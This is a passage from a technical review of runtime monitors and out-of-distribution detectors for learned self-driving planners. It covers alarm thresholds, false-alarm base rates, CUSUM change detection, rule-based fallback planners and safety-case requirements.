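Results for parts of the monitor agree with the audit to some extent. Removing the vectors about the car itself from DriveTransformer's monitor cut the share of failures it warned about from 49.7% to 31.0%, at a false-alarm rate of 5% of frames. Those vectors describe the car's motion and intended manoeuvre, and much of that information is also in the car's state and planned trajectory. But a monitor that used only the vectors about road users still had an AUROC of 81.2%. Oddly, adding the map vectors lowered this to 78.4%, so differences of two or three points between versions may be due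 to chance.

*CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents another trained monitor, which Advani and colleagues call RiskMonitor. It adapts loss prediction, in which an added network learns to predict the main network's error. In VAD and UniAD, the monitor reads the internal vectors for the car's plan and for other road users' motion, and predicts when the plan will have a high collision loss.

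For both monitors, as in the audit, predicting failures from internal features doesn't show that a monitor needs those features. Testing that would mean adding them to a monitor trained on the planner's outputs. Running this test on Liang and colleagues' routes would settle most of the apparent conflict, because the failures there come from closed-loop driving and don't depend on a comparison with a human path.

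### Trained monitors in unfamiliar scenes

A monitor trained on failures can also encounter scenes unlike its training data. A crash with an unfamiliar cause may not resemble any failure in that data. This is the best remaining argument for running a novelty score alongside the monitor, even if the score predicts ordinary failures badly.

Liang and colleagues provide the only direct evidence here on how well such a monitor transfers. Without retraining, their monitor reached AUROCs of 80.7% to 92.3% on 220 new routes and 76.9% to 87.8% on 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark. All these routes come from the same simulator as the training routes, and the team didn't choose them for strange objects or situations. A stricter test would measure the monitor separately on scenes that a novelty detector flags and scenes it doesn't. If the monitor did much worse on the flagged scenes, the novelty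 score would be useful as a warning about the monitor as well as the planner.

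## How is a score turned into an alarm in a moving car?

A score becomes an alarm once someone chooses a threshold and decides what the car does when the score falls below it. At the setting most tests use, the ready-made scores would flag a frame of ordinary driving every two seconds on average and still miss most unfamiliar scenes. A usable alarm therefore has to combine many frames and trigger a response that does little harm when the alarm is false.

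### Setting the threshold

Developers set the alarm threshold by scoring familiar drives that neither the planner nor the detector was trained on. With 2,000 such scenes and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 100th lowest score. A detector usually rates its own training scenes as too familiar, so a threshold based on them would flag more than 5% of new familiar scenes. Developers should hold out whole drives, because single held-out frames would still have near-copies in the training data.

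An alarm threshold can be set without any unfamiliar scenes. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, for example, set one monitor's threshold so that it rejected 30% of an image classifier's training images, a deliberately cautious choice.

Choosing the threshold that best separates the familiar and unfamiliar test scenes would make the test results look better, but the results would then apply only to those scenes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) warns that models may do well on known kinds of unfamiliar data and poorly on new kinds. A team that tunes on unfamiliar scenes should test on different kinds, for instance by tuning on construction sites and testing on animals in the road.

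Setting a low false-alarm rate requires a lot of held-out driving data. Developers can't set a rate of one in 10,000 from 2,000 scenes, because even a threshold at the lowest score among them gives a rate of about one in 2,000.

### How many alarms are right?

At 10 frames a second, an hour of familiar driving has 36,000 frames. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar frames falsely flags the other 5%, or 1,800 an hour. At that threshold, a detector with an FPR95 of 77%, about the average for kNN in open loop, misses 77% of unfamiliar scenes.

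Most alarms will be false if unfamiliar scenes are rare. The table shows what happens in a million scenes when 5% of the familiar ones raise an alarm.

| Unfamiliar scenes | Share caught | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 230 | 49,950 | 1 in 218 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45% | 450 | 49,950 | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 49,950 | 1 in 51 |
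| 1 in 20 | 23% | 11,500 | 47,500 | 1 in 5 |

The second row corresponds to Wang and colleagues' flow detector in open loop. Even if a detector caught every unfamiliar scene, 50 of every 51 alarms would be false alarms from familiar scenes. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. The last row uses the share of rare scenario types in nuPlan's data.

A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but also catches fewer unfamiliar scenes. If familiar and unfamiliar scores follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart, the AUROC is 76%, close to kNN's average. In that case, cutting false alarms from 49,950 to 230 would reduce the share of unfamiliar scenes caught to about 6 in 1,000.

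### Frames are not separate events

These counts treat every frame as a separate event, but consecutive frames are nearly identical. A car waiting behind a van for 30 seconds produces 300 similar frames, and if one of them falls below the threshold, most of the others probably will too. The 1,800 flagged frames could therefore be six long episodes or hundreds of short ones. Developers would have to count episodes on real drives to find out.

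Correlation also limits how much repeated frames of a strange scene help a detector. Suppose the scene lasts five seconds, or 50 frames, and each frame has a 77% chance of passing. If the frames were independent, the chance that all 50 passed would be about two in a million. If they were perfectly correlated, it would still be 77%. The true figure lies between these, and Wang and colleagues give only one result per scenario, which isn't enough to narrow the range.

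### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed. At each step it updates the total S by

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln( g(ε_t) / f(ε_t) )),

and it raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b. Here ε is the monitored quantity, f its distribution in familiar driving and g its distribution after the change. Values that are more likely under g raise the total, and values that are more likely under f lower it, though never below zero.

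To apply this to a planner, let u be a frame's unfamiliarity, scaled so that familiar frames have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If unfamiliar frames have mean 1 and the same standard deviation, each step adds u − 0.5. With b = 4, the alarm comes at the seventh frame below.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity u | 0.2 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
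| Change | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Total S | 0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The high value in frame 2 isn't enough to raise an alarm. A higher b makes false alarms rarer but delays the correct ones. If frames were independent, b = 4 would give a false alarm about every 34 seconds at 10 frames a second, with an average delay of 0.8 seconds. Raising b to 8.6 would increase the time between false alarms to an hour, but the delay to only 1.8 seconds. A single-frame threshold set to give one false alarm an hour would take about 82 seconds on average to react.

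In real traffic the gain will be smaller, because CUSUM filters out brief noise but not errors that persist from frame to frame. If a strange scene's features look ordinary in one frame, they will probably look ordinary in the next, and the total won't grow. A harmless scene that scores u = 1 throughout a long wait would reach any of these thresholds within two seconds.

### Guo and Su's version

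Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied CUSUM to the errors of networks that forecast other road users' movements. They found that these errors fall into two groups, low and high, and that a drive switches between them. Errors are high in a busy city centre and lower on a motorway, so one threshold can't suit both. Their detector uses each new error to identify which group is active and keeps a separate total and threshold for each group.

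They tested it with different amounts of knowledge about the errors after the change:

| Knowledge of the changed errors | Delay (steps) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 8.2 | 95% |
| Mean and variance | 9.1 | 93% |
| None | 12.4 | 89.5% |

The last row covers a car meeting something new, which the detector models as a fixed upward shift in the familiar error distribution. At 50 km/h and 10 steps a second, the car travels about 17 metres in 12.4 steps. If the forecaster updates only twice a second, the car travels 86 metres. An error averaged over a whole forecast also can't be calculated until the forecast period has passed.

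The false-alarm rate was about 0.035 in all three cases. Guo and Su define this rate as one divided by the average number of steps between false alarms, so 0.035 would mean a false alarm about every 29 steps. In their separate simulations, false alarms were 2,200 to 3,000 steps apart, with delays of 11 to 13 steps. The two results evidently come from different settings, and only the second false-alarm rate is near what a car could tolerate.

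The test also favours a detector that monitors forecast errors. Guo and Su created the unfamiliar data by altering recorded tracks in physically plausible ways that made the forecasts worse, so the errors were certain to rise. On one dataset, they rose by 27% to 31%. A planner's novelty score isn't certain to rise in an unfamiliar scene. In the LunarLander tests, where a rise wasn't guaranteed either, another CUSUM detector did no better than guessing.

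### What the car can do after an alarm

The mildest response is to save the recording for later training, one of two uses that Wang and colleagues propose. If 1 flagged scene in 218 is unfamiliar, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall, the saved recordings contain 4.6 times the usual share of unfamiliar scenes. That is a worthwhile gain, and a false alarm only adds a recording to store and sort.

An alarm can also override the plan and start a fallback, such as handing control to a human. A driver who finds nothing wrong after 217 of 218 alarms will probably start ignoring them, and a driverless car has nobody who can take over at short notice.

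Slowing down is less disruptive than a handover and needs no human. Braking at 4 m/s², which is still fairly comfortable, a car stops in about 24 metres from 50 km/h and about 9 metres from 30 km/h. The car could also slow in proportion to the score, so a mildly unusual scene would delay it only slightly.

Stopping at every alarm disrupts driving much more. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* tested this response in CARLA. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while various disturbances affected the camera image, and the monitor checked the image's contrast and the consistency of the detected objects. Without the monitor, 15% of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of those accidents but cut the time the car spent driving by 80%. When the paper instead counted detection errors frame by frame, the same monitor seemed to remove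 most of the hazard with little drawback.

The 80% is partly a result of the set-up, since a stopped car never started again. But the test counted only collisions with the pedestrian, so it did not measure the danger that a sudden stop poses to traffic behind.

### Falling back on rules

A car can also give a rule-based planner more influence when a scene looks unfamiliar. In the 2024 system *RuleFuser*, a rule-based planner and a learned planner rate the same candidate trajectories, and their ratings work like votes. The rule-based planner always has the same number of votes, while the learned planner gets more when the training data cover the scene better.

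Suppose the rules give 80 votes to staying behind a slow van and 20 to overtaking. In a familiar scene, the learned planner adds 90 votes for staying and 810 for overtaking, so the car overtakes by 830 votes to 170. In an unfamiliar scene, it adds only 5 for staying and 45 for overtaking, so the car stays behind the van by 85 votes to 65, even though the learned planner's votes still split nine to one for overtaking. This method needs no alarm threshold, but someone still has to choose how many votes the rules get.

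In open-loop tests, a version trained in Boston and tested in Singapore scored 58% lower than the learned planner alone on a combined measure of collisions and off-road driving, where lower is better. Most of that gain came from the rule-based planner, which did nearly as well by itself. A version trained in Singapore and tested in Boston improved by only 19%. The learned planner's total votes fell by just a fifth from Singapore to Boston, compared with two thirds in the first test. The rule-based planner alone also collided more often in Boston than the learned one, because it treated other cars as moving at a constant speed.

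Rules are not always the safer choice. In the new cities Canevaro and colleagues tested, PDM-Closed did better than PLUTO in non-reactive runs but worse in reactive ones. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reverses the usual order by driving with PDM-Closed by default and switching to a learned policy when the rules find no valid manoeuvre, partly because PDM-Closed can't change lanes.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) runs a partly learned planner and PDM-Closed side by side. A shared check rejects any plan that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, a scoring rule picks the best remaining plan, and the car brakes hard if none remains. On the 1,118 scenarios of Val14, each original planner had 25 at-fault collisions and the combination had 16. With the shared check added, one planner alone had 15 and the other 17, so the check accounts for the gain in safety.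 Having two planners mainly improved the driving score, which rose from 44 to 54 on a set of unusual scenes.

Emergency braking occurred in 0.12% of time steps, far below the 5% of familiar frames that a typical novelty threshold flags. But the check responds to predicted collisions rather than unfamiliarity, and it relies on the same constant-speed forecasts that failed in Boston. A novelty score could complement it by making the car slow down or keep more distance when those forecasts are less reliable, though Le Large and colleagues didn't test this.

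*Centaur* points out that fallback layers of pre-defined safe actions take expert knowledge and manual work to design, don't improve with more data, and limit what the learned planner can achieve.

### What safety assurance asks of a monitor

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That use includes the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic the car is designed for. In their October 2025 review, Hodge and colleagues distinguish scenes outside this domain from scenes inside it that the training data cover poorly. A foreign traffic sign may be outside the domain, while a rare domestic one is a gap in the training data. A novelty score doesn't separate the two, although a scene outside the domain may mean that the car should not be driving there at all.

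They ask for measurable requirements, such as a stated false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, instead of "a robust OOD detector". FPR95 has this form, but a requirement for a moving car should also include time. It might allow one false episode in ten hours and require a warning within a second for each listed kind of unfamiliar scene. They consider a low miss rate more important than a high AUROC, but warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

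The review also recommends guarantees on worst-case running time, which few papers report. Wang and colleagues, for example, report only typical times. For longer tasks, the monitor should account for correlations over time.

Meeting such targets wouldn't prove the car is safe. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe", and note that a system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards. Developers must show how a missed scene or a false alarm affects the whole car, and define in advance what each alert triggers. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, similarly calls for an assurance argument and measures during operation.

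Developers have to maintain the detector after release because roads and traffic change. If the alerts lead them to retrain the planner, its latent features and logits change, so the developers also have to refit the detector, reset its threshold on held-out drives, and update the safety case.
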